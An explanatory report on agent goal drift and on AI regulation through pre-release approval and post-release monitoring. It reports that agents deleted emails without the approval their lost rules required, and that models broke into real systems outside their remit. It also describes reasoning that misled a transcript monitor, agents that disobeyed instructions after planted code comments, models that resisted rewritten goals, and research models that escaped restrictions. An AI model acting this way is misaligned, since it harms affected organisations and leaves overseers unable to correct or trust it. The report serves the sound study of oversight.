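| Gemini 2.5 Flash | No | Not consistently | Reliably |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, thinking | Partly | Not consistently | Mostly |
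| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Not consistently | Not consistently | Rarely |
| Qwen3-235B | No | Not consistently | Rarely |

The starting instruction was still in the context in all these runs. It explicitly told the agent to pursue one goal, ignore the other and reconsider its existing investments every quarter. The full instruction helped GPT-5 mini a great deal compared with a prompt that left out the sentence about existing investments, but it made little difference to most of the other models.

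Many models also understood the instruction. After taking over from GPT-4o mini, they often named the right goal and invested new money to match it, but kept the old holdings. This resembles the gap between belief and action that Okcu and colleagues found in single moves. In a run without an inherited history, Qwen3-235B described two holdings as "prime candidates for sale" and then kept them because nobody had explicitly ordered it to sell. It may have taken its instructions too literally more than it changed its goal, but the effect on the portfolio is the same.

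A general habit of obeying the system prompt didn't protect the models either. When Menon and colleagues put an order in a user's message that contradicted the system prompt, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any model outside the GPT family, yet it readily adopted GPT-4o mini's drift. The instruction appears once in the context, whereas the history contains dozens of examples of the agent doing something else. If models partly imitate their own context, the examples can outweigh the instruction even when the two don't openly conflict.

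The effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered from an inherited history, and only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after the pressure test. Menon and colleagues suggest that sorting a queue is less ambiguous than managing a portfolio. All the models in the first test also inherited the same run by GPT-4o mini, so a different history might have had a stronger or weaker effect.

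### Rules that drop out of the context

On longer tasks, an agent may lose the instruction altogether. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent approaches the limit, its software usually prompts it to summarise its work and continue from the summary, which is called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied compaction in agents that had to rebuild existing programs and were not allowed to copy the original, use the internet or wrap the original in new code.

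On average, the first summary omitted about one of these three rules and the tenth omitted about two, although the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist. Once a summary leaves out a rule, later summaries can't restore it. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76, and GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

In 44 coding sessions with real users, summaries of the conversation dropped 6.2% of the instructions about what to build, but about 36% of those about how to work or what to leave alone. An agent can often rediscover what it is building by reading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation. Checking results is a poor way to notice the loss, since changing how often the conversation was compacted into a summary made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

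In an example from *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026), a user required approval before an agent deleted any emails. The summary left out that condition, and the agent deleted ten emails without asking. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) isolates the cause by comparing summaries with and without the rules. Agents broke the rules in 87% of cases when the summary omitted them and in none when it kept them. A fairly simple remedy is to store the rules separately and put them back after every compaction. This won't prevent every violation, since the agents that cheated in Salle and colleagues' experiment had started cheating before the first summary.

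### A premise held too firmly

Agents can also fail by keeping an initial commitment after the facts have changed. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic examined four incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. The models were doing security exercises and had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to it.

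Mythos 5 started with the sensible assumption that its surroundings were simulated and kept it for most of its roughly 1,900 actions. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence for only 1% of its actions. It treated the rest as part of the simulation or didn't consider whether it was real.

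Anthropic also paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting real systems. Soon after committing to its plan, the model acknowledged this possibility in up to 88% of answers. That share later fell close to zero, then jumped to about 40% after one compaction, so rewriting the context can weaken a model's assumptions as well as remove a rule.

Recognising the danger was not enough to stop the model. At one decision point, stronger evidence that the systems were real raised the share of runs in which it described them as real from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned its original route only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

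A reminder to stay within the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it was the latest message, and 40% of the time when the model had taken three more turns. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect. It resembles the imitation that Arike and colleagues found, except that here the agent's own activity outweighed new evidence as well as an instruction.

An unreleased research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a replica. It later recognised a real company's name, revised its premise and stopped its attack. This was the right decision, but the model did not make it reliably. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It always did so when Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the company was real.

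The written reasoning also misled a monitor designed to review transcripts afterwards. Because Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as simulated, the monitor flagged only about 1% of its actions. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. But for the research model, the monitor needed the reasoning, because the harm wasn't clear from the actions alone.

Newer models did better in simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. These rates are hard to apply to real work because the tests were designed to provoke such actions, and the models were right when they said the environment was simulated. Anthropic was also investigating its own models and relied heavily on other language models to classify the evidence. It has agreed to an independent investigation by METR,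 which evaluates AI systems.

### Telling justified revision from drift

A supervisor who measured only how far each model moved from its starting commitment would have flagged the research model for stopping and approved of Mythos 5's consistency. A change of course is justified if new information supports it and the agent has the authority to make it; otherwise it is drift. Keeping a commitment can also be unjustified if the agent has good evidence against the premise behind it.

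Coding agents are a harder case. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave agents 12 programming tasks and a rule in the system prompt. In one experiment, the rule was to make payment software faster by skipping a repeated check of the user's credentials. The researchers added code comments in favor of the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. When the rule instead required the check, the model seldom drifted towards skipping it for speed.

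The agent's decision was risky, even though a security engineer might agree with it. The agent couldn't verify who had written the comments, and someone with access to the code could plant a false warning to make it disobey legitimate instructions. Values that favour caution don't remove this risk. Similar comments led another model, Grok Code Fast 1, to export users' personal data without anonymising it, against its instructions. When comments conflict with an agent's instructions, it should report the conflict and let the operator decide.

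To judge a change like this, a supervisor needs a copy of the original goal and rules that the agent can't summarise or rewrite, and a record of who may change them. In the simulated fund, the managers could set a new goal but an unhappy investor could not. The supervisor also needs to know what the agent learned before it changed course, and from whom. The source mattered for Claude Opus 4.7, which knew its target was a real company but assumed it had permission. A no-access notice on the company's system cut its rate of action against the target from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut it to zero.

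The supervisor then has to determine whether the agent is basing its decision on the evidence or on its own history. One way is to give a fresh copy of the model the original instructions and the new evidence, without the record of earlier actions, and compare its judgement with the agent's. The gap between 79% and 1% for Mythos 5 is an example of the difference a biased history can make in such a test. The test can give a false sign of drift, because the history may contain facts that the fresh copy needs, and it can miss poor judgement, because both copies may share a bias. The supervisor should also check the state of the work, including anything the agent has left undone, and read the actions both with and without the agent's explanation.

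Menon and colleagues warn that agents made more resistant to drift may also resist correction. In their experiment, some models kept pursuing profit after the researchers had rewritten the goal. An agent therefore needs a way to stop when its instructions no longer fit the situation. When Anthropic gave the research model a command for ending an impossible task without penalty, the model always used it within four turns of losing its original target. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to use such a command to end its task, but the command didn't work.

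## Approval before release and supervision afterwards in AI regulation

An agent can drift from its instructions within hours, and an AI product can drift from what its maker promised over several years, as the company updates it and customers find new uses for it. Legislators have to decide how much to check before a company may sell a product and how much to check afterwards. Most laws do some of both, but people disagree about which deserves more effort. The answer depends on how well tests before release predict later behaviour and how much harm occurs before anyone notices a problem.

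### The case for control before release

The usual model for strict control before release is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US agency that decides whether companies may sell drugs and many medical devices. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that a regulator is potentially most powerful when it must approve a product before sale. A company that can't earn money from a product without permission has a strong incentive to answer the regulator's questions. After release, the FDA can still monitor the market and seek recalls, but it has less power and a worse record. Fines often don't compensate for that lost power, because the largest technology companies can treat them as an ordinary expense.

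Approval also makes companies produce evidence. According to AI Now, the drug industry was largely opaque until a regulator made research a condition of sale. The FDA checks that a drug is both safe and effective, while AI policy has concentrated on harm. Without evidence of a product's benefits, a regulator can't judge whether they justify its risks.

The buyer of an AI system is often not the person it affects. An employer may be satisfied with a hiring tool that wrongly rejects good applicants, because the employer never sees how they would have performed. The applicants can't switch to a different tool, so the market may not correct the fault. In medicine, doctors and insurers provide another check by refusing to prescribe or pay for drugs they distrust, but AI has few equivalents.

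Control before release matters most when harm is irreversible. Recalling a diagnostic tool removes it from sale but doesn't undo the harm to a patient whose cancer it missed. If a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download, it can't recall the model, so its last chance to prevent misuse is before release.

AI Now doesn't say whether the United States needs a new AI agency. It describes several weaknesses of the FDA: regulatory hurdles reduce competition, staff move between the agency and the industry, and the companies under review pay fees that fund the reviews. The FDA's approach suits some AI products better than others. A regulator can test a program that detects one disease, but nobody can list in advance every harm that a foundation model, a general model on which other companies build products, might cause. For those models, AI Now suggests looking at how financial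 regulators handle system-wide risks.

### What tests before release can miss

Suppose a program for reading medical scans makes a dangerous mistake in a fraction $f$ of cases. The probability that a trial of $n$ independent cases contains no such mistake is

$$(1-f)^n$$

If a program fails once in 1,000 cases, a trial with 500 cases has a 61% chance of missing the fault, and a trial with 3,000 cases has a 5% chance. If the fault occurs once in a million cases, a trial needs about three million cases to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%.

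If hospitals use the program on 20,000 scans a day, the more common fault will occur about 20 times a day. Monitoring could reveal it quickly, but only if someone checks the readings against reliable diagnoses. If finding the fault takes two weeks, about 280 patients will have received a dangerous misreading. Testing before release prevents this harm if it finds the fault, and monitoring limits the harm from faults that testing misses.

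The calculation is also valid only if the trial resembles later use. If a hospital buys a new scanner or starts to treat older patients, the program's error rate may rise even though nobody has changed its code. A larger trial before release wouldn't reveal this unless it included the new conditions.

Generative AI makes representative testing even harder. On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (docket FDA-2026-N-7874). RAPS (2026), a news service for regulatory professionals, quotes the paper's explanation that for these devices "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for the usual tests on a representative sample.

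The paper therefore considers modelling the assessment of a device's competence on the training of doctors. According to the FDA's announcement (2026), the device would undergo benchmark tests and then clinical confirmation before it reached patients. The law firm Katten (2026) explains that the evidence required would depend on how much the device's output matters to a patient's care and how independently the device acts. A device that calculates a risk score for a doctor to read would face lighter requirements than one that prescribes medicine.

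Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release if it can rely more on monitoring afterwards. Patients might get useful devices sooner. But if AI Now is right about when regulators have most power, the FDA would give up some of its influence in return for evidence that companies have less reason to supply. An approval that expired unless the company kept producing evidence would preserve more of that influence.

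Monitoring these devices would also be difficult. Katten notes that a manufacturer may have to monitor both its own model and the foundation model its product is built on. Another company usually controls the foundation model, and an update could change how an approved device behaves without any decision by the manufacturer.

One possible remedy is for the foundation model's developer to give the FDA a file of information to use in its reviews. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that submitting the file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

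None of this is policy yet. The FDA says the paper is neither draft nor final guidance and doesn't address whether the agency would need new legal powers. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, counts 26 questions in it, including some about agents. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. Crowell & Moring reported that nearly a year before the paper appeared, the FDA had asked for practical ways to measure how AI devices perform in real use, so it was still looking for the methods that any shift towards monitoring would need.

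### Approving later changes in advance

Medical device law already has a way to approve a product that its maker intends to change. Significant changes to a device normally require a new submission to the FDA. In 2022, Congress allowed manufacturers to include a predetermined change control plan in their original application. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described in it without applying again.

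The agency's guidance on AI devices, which it finalised in December 2024, divides such a plan into three parts. The first describes the intended changes. The second sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

For example, the maker of a program that detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it for a new type of scanner. The company could commit to testing each new version on scans kept out of the training data, and to releasing it only if it detected at least as many strokes as before without more false alarms. If the company also wanted the program to detect tumours, it would need new permission, because the plan covers only changes within the device's intended use.

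The manufacturer commits to the plan at the start, but the plan's safety depends on later tests. If the manufacturer skips them or chooses easy cases, the original approval offers little protection. The plan also covers only the manufacturer's deliberate changes, so it doesn't detect a change in the patient population or stop a foundation model's developer from releasing an update.

### How the EU AI Act combines the two

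The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest rules short of a ban to "high-risk" systems. These include AI used for purposes that the Act lists, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement, and AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices and toys.

Before selling a high-risk system, its provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and security. Providers assess many systems themselves, but some systems are assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the task.

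Article 43 requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For example, if a company sells a program that ranks job applicants and then starts offering it for deciding which employees to dismiss, the purpose has changed and the company must assess the system again. Another company that makes a substantial modification takes on the provider's duties.

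The Act also has an equivalent of the American change plan. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in the original assessment and documentation don't count as substantial modifications.

Article 72, on post-market monitoring, requires providers to collect and analyse data on how a high-risk system performs throughout its life, so that they can tell whether it still meets the requirements. The monitoring plan forms part of the technical documentation, so before a provider can sell a system, it must decide how to monitor it. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them, and within 10 days if someone has died. Authorities can order a provider to correct a system or withdraw it from the market.

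In principle, assessment and monitoring make up for each other's weaknesses. The assessment can stop a bad system before it harms anyone, and a new assessment covers major changes by the provider. Monitoring can reveal faults that appear even when the provider has changed nothing. But the provider does most of this work itself, and it will seek a new assessment only if it recognises that a modification is substantial.

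### Which European duties apply now

Most of the high-risk regime has not started. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The table draws on that regulation and on a summary by the law firm Cooley.

| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Obeying the original bans on certain AI practices | 2 February 2025 |
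| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| Telling people that they are dealing with a chatbot, and disclosing deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
| Obeying new bans on AI that produces sexual images without consent or child abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in the listed uses | 2 December 2027 |
| Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

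It is less clear when Article 72 takes effect. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in a database of digital laws, says that monitoring and incident reporting have applied to high-risk AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Articles 72 and 73 are in a different chapter.

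However, the Omnibus postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk. The regulation also exempts systems already on the market when those rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. The monitoring duty may therefore be in force, but it probably applies to few or no systems yet.

The exemption for existing systems relies heavily on the starting point, because the date of the first sale matters more than how well a system performs later. Under the EU regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without certification, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could in principle remain on sale for years without a conformity assessment. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

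The Omnibus also loosened the rules on monitoring plans. The original Act required the European Commission to adopt a binding template, but the Commission will now publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk requirements apply. Companies will be able to design monitoring to suit their products, but authorities may find it harder to compare the results.

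### Criticisms of the European checks

Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, examined who checks AI systems before release. For the listed uses other than biometrics, such as hiring, education and law enforcement, providers assess their own systems without a notified body. For biometric systems, such as face recognition, providers can generally choose self-assessment if they fully apply official standards, and otherwise need a notified body. This weakens the analogy with the FDA, because a company that checks its own work has to produce documents but doesn't have to persuade an independent reviewer before it can sell.

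AI in regulated products follows the procedures in existing product laws, and it counts as high-risk only if the product law already requires a third party to assess the product. Jacobs and colleagues argue that this ties the classification to laws that give too little weight to risks specific to AI. For example, AI could introduce new ways for a product to fail, but if the product law doesn't require a third-party assessment, the system will not count as high-risk by this route. They also question whether procedures meant for other products are suitable for assessing AI.

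Earlier critics objected that private assessment bodies have contracts with the companies they check, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Jacobs and colleagues write in a personal capacity, but they work for the German Accreditation Body, which oversees such organisations. They have relevant expertise, but their employer has an interest in how the system works.

Hacker, Kilian and Costas (2025), in *"Simplifying" European AI Regulation*, report on 15 interviews and a workshop with 15 participants from companies and civil society groups, all held in September and October 2025. Most supported the EU AI Act's aims. Their complaints included documentation that repeats what other laws already require, high costs for small firms, and notified bodies without enough capacity. A shortage of these assessors would delay safe products as well as unsafe ones.

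Some participants also questioned fixed risk categories because the harm a system can do often depends on its context. This is an argument for supervision after release, since a provider can't foresee every context. The interviews also revealed ways companies might respond to the rules, such as avoiding high-risk products, choosing designs that attract less regulation, or what Hacker and colleagues call "calculated non-compliance". Civil society groups warned that simplifying the Act could weaken people's rights.

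The study can't show how common these views are. The sample was small and selected, and the German AI Association, an industry body, supported the work. The interviews took place before the Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, so they don't show whether the delay has solved any of the problems.

### Rules for the most capable models

Laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, differ in when they apply. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order set up a framework under which developers give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) explains that the framework is officially voluntary and that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, but argues that it works as licensing in practice. OpenAI limited the first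 release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. On 12 June, the Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

The withdrawal complicates AI Now's claim that regulators lose power after release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can cut off access quickly, whereas a drug maker has to trace packets in pharmacies and homes. But the government's power improves safety only if officials act on good evidence. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) reports that officials would not disclose details of the testing framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government tests or what result would lead it to object.

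State laws rely more on disclosure. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) compares the New York law with California's SB 53. Both laws require large developers to publish safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and manage severe risks, and to report critical safety incidents. Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and 72 hours in New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the first state law to require independent audits of large frontier developers.

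| Rule | Main check | When it acts | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Government access to the model | Up to 30 days before release | Officially voluntary |
| California SB 53 | Published framework and incident reports | Before release, and within 15 days of an incident | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Published framework and incident reports | Before release, and within 72 hours of an incident | Takes effect in January 2027 |
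| Illinois SB 315 | Independent audit | Every year | Audits start in 2028 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Risk assessment, reports to the AI Office and incident reports | Before and after release | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |

Incident reports usually come too late to stop the incident, since an agent can take thousands of actions before a 72-hour reporting deadline, let alone a 15-day one. The reports mainly help regulators and other developers prevent the next incident, and they also give authorities a basis for penalties. Annual audits are even slower. A developer may release several models between audits, so an auditor will probably learn more about how the company makes decisions than about any one model.

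The EU's rules for general-purpose models cover the longest period. Providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning risk that could affect society as a whole, must evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice sets out how to do this. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send a report on each such model to the AI Office, the EU body that enforces these rules, around the time of release, and to keep assessing the model's risks afterwards. According to the European Union, the code has limited legal effect, and a company that follows it isn't presumed to comply with the law.

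Developers also have to reconcile the requirements of these laws. OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet both SB 53 and the EU code. The framework applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to models it uses internally that might circumvent oversight. Covering internal models matters because a model can do harm before it is released.

### Reviews before a company releases a model

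In July 2026, an internal OpenAI research model escaped its restrictions during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had no plans to release the model, so a check at release would not have covered it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the controls that the company tightened after the incident. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company divides a model's life into research, staff use and customer release. A model can move to the next stage only after a safety review of both the model and its safeguards.

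| Stage | Where the model works | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | In isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Use by staff | On real work outside isolation, with access to the internet, internal messages and source code | Training to behave as intended, automated filters and monitoring |
| Release to customers | Among a much wider range of users and tasks | Training to behave as intended, automated filters and later investigation of misuse |

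OpenAI changes its safeguards at each stage because the risks differ. During research, the company doesn't yet trust the model's training to prevent harm, so it relies on isolation. Before staff use the model, the company tests whether it evades restrictions and replays records of earlier programming work to see how the model behaves. Before public release, the company looks again at warnings from staff use. Monitoring at one stage therefore provides evidence for the next approval that a single review at the end of training couldn't provide.

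An incident on 20 September 2026 shows how long supervision can take to work. An agent in training exploited a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. But according to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. The company then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. It now has a central system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which removes much of the technical delay, though someone still has to decide to give the order.

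OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) says that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation during training, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI describes safety cases as a goal, and says they are harder to construct for AI because new behaviour appears as models become more capable.

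Unlike legal approval, these reviews let the company write the rules, judge its own evidence and gain financially if the model passes. Its safety advisory group can examine decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them, but both are part of the same organisation. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) announces that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, will assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from within the company. This gives outsiders better access than published reports would, but it would be a stronger check if they could also block a release.

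### How far the comparison with reasoning goes

A regulator who approves a product before release, like a supervisor who approves the start of a model's reasoning, assumes that what was approved will persist. The EU's exemption for unchanged designs depends heavily on this assumption. The assumption is safest for a narrow product in stable surroundings, just as a good start is most reliable when later steps rarely go wrong.

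Both also need a rule for acceptable change. Change control plans and the EU's test for substantial modification let a product improve without every update counting as a breach. Similarly, a supervisor of an agent has to separate justified revision from drift. A plan approved in advance makes this easier because it specifies which changes are allowed and what evidence they need.

Faults do more damage when they are found late, both in AI regulation and in the supervision of a model's reasoning. Regular checks limit how long a fault can go unnoticed, as evenly spaced checkpoints do in a chain of reasoning. If an action could cause irreversible harm, such as releasing a model's parameters or deleting a customer's files, the check has to come before the action.

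Approval before release is closer to supervision during training than to supervision of an opening, because a regulator can examine thousands of complete trajectories and their results during testing, before a product goes on sale. Monitoring after release is closer to supervision at run time. Evidence that the first 15% of a chain of thought often determines its answer therefore doesn't support the view that approval before release is enough.

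It is also much harder to show that a law caused an improvement than to measure how a sentence affects the rest of a model's reasoning. Researchers can generate a hundred continuations from the same sentence, but a regulator can't launch the same product a hundred times under different rules.

The most important difference between regulating companies and supervising a model's reasoning is that companies respond to rules before anyone applies them. They can avoid a regulated market, redesign a product to escape a category, lobby for a delay or decide that a fine is affordable. They may also improve their safety work because they saw a competitor pay a penalty. A chain of thought is text, so a threat of punishment can't deter it. Training can teach a model to anticipate what a grader rewards, but the developer chooses that training and is responsible for it.

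The Omnibus gives companies under investigation by the AI Office the right to see the evidence against them and allows the EU's Court of Justice to review fines. A supervisor can stop a model mid-sentence at the first sign of trouble, without a hearing. A regulator usually has to establish the facts first, so continuing supervision by law will tend to be slower than a developer's own monitoring.
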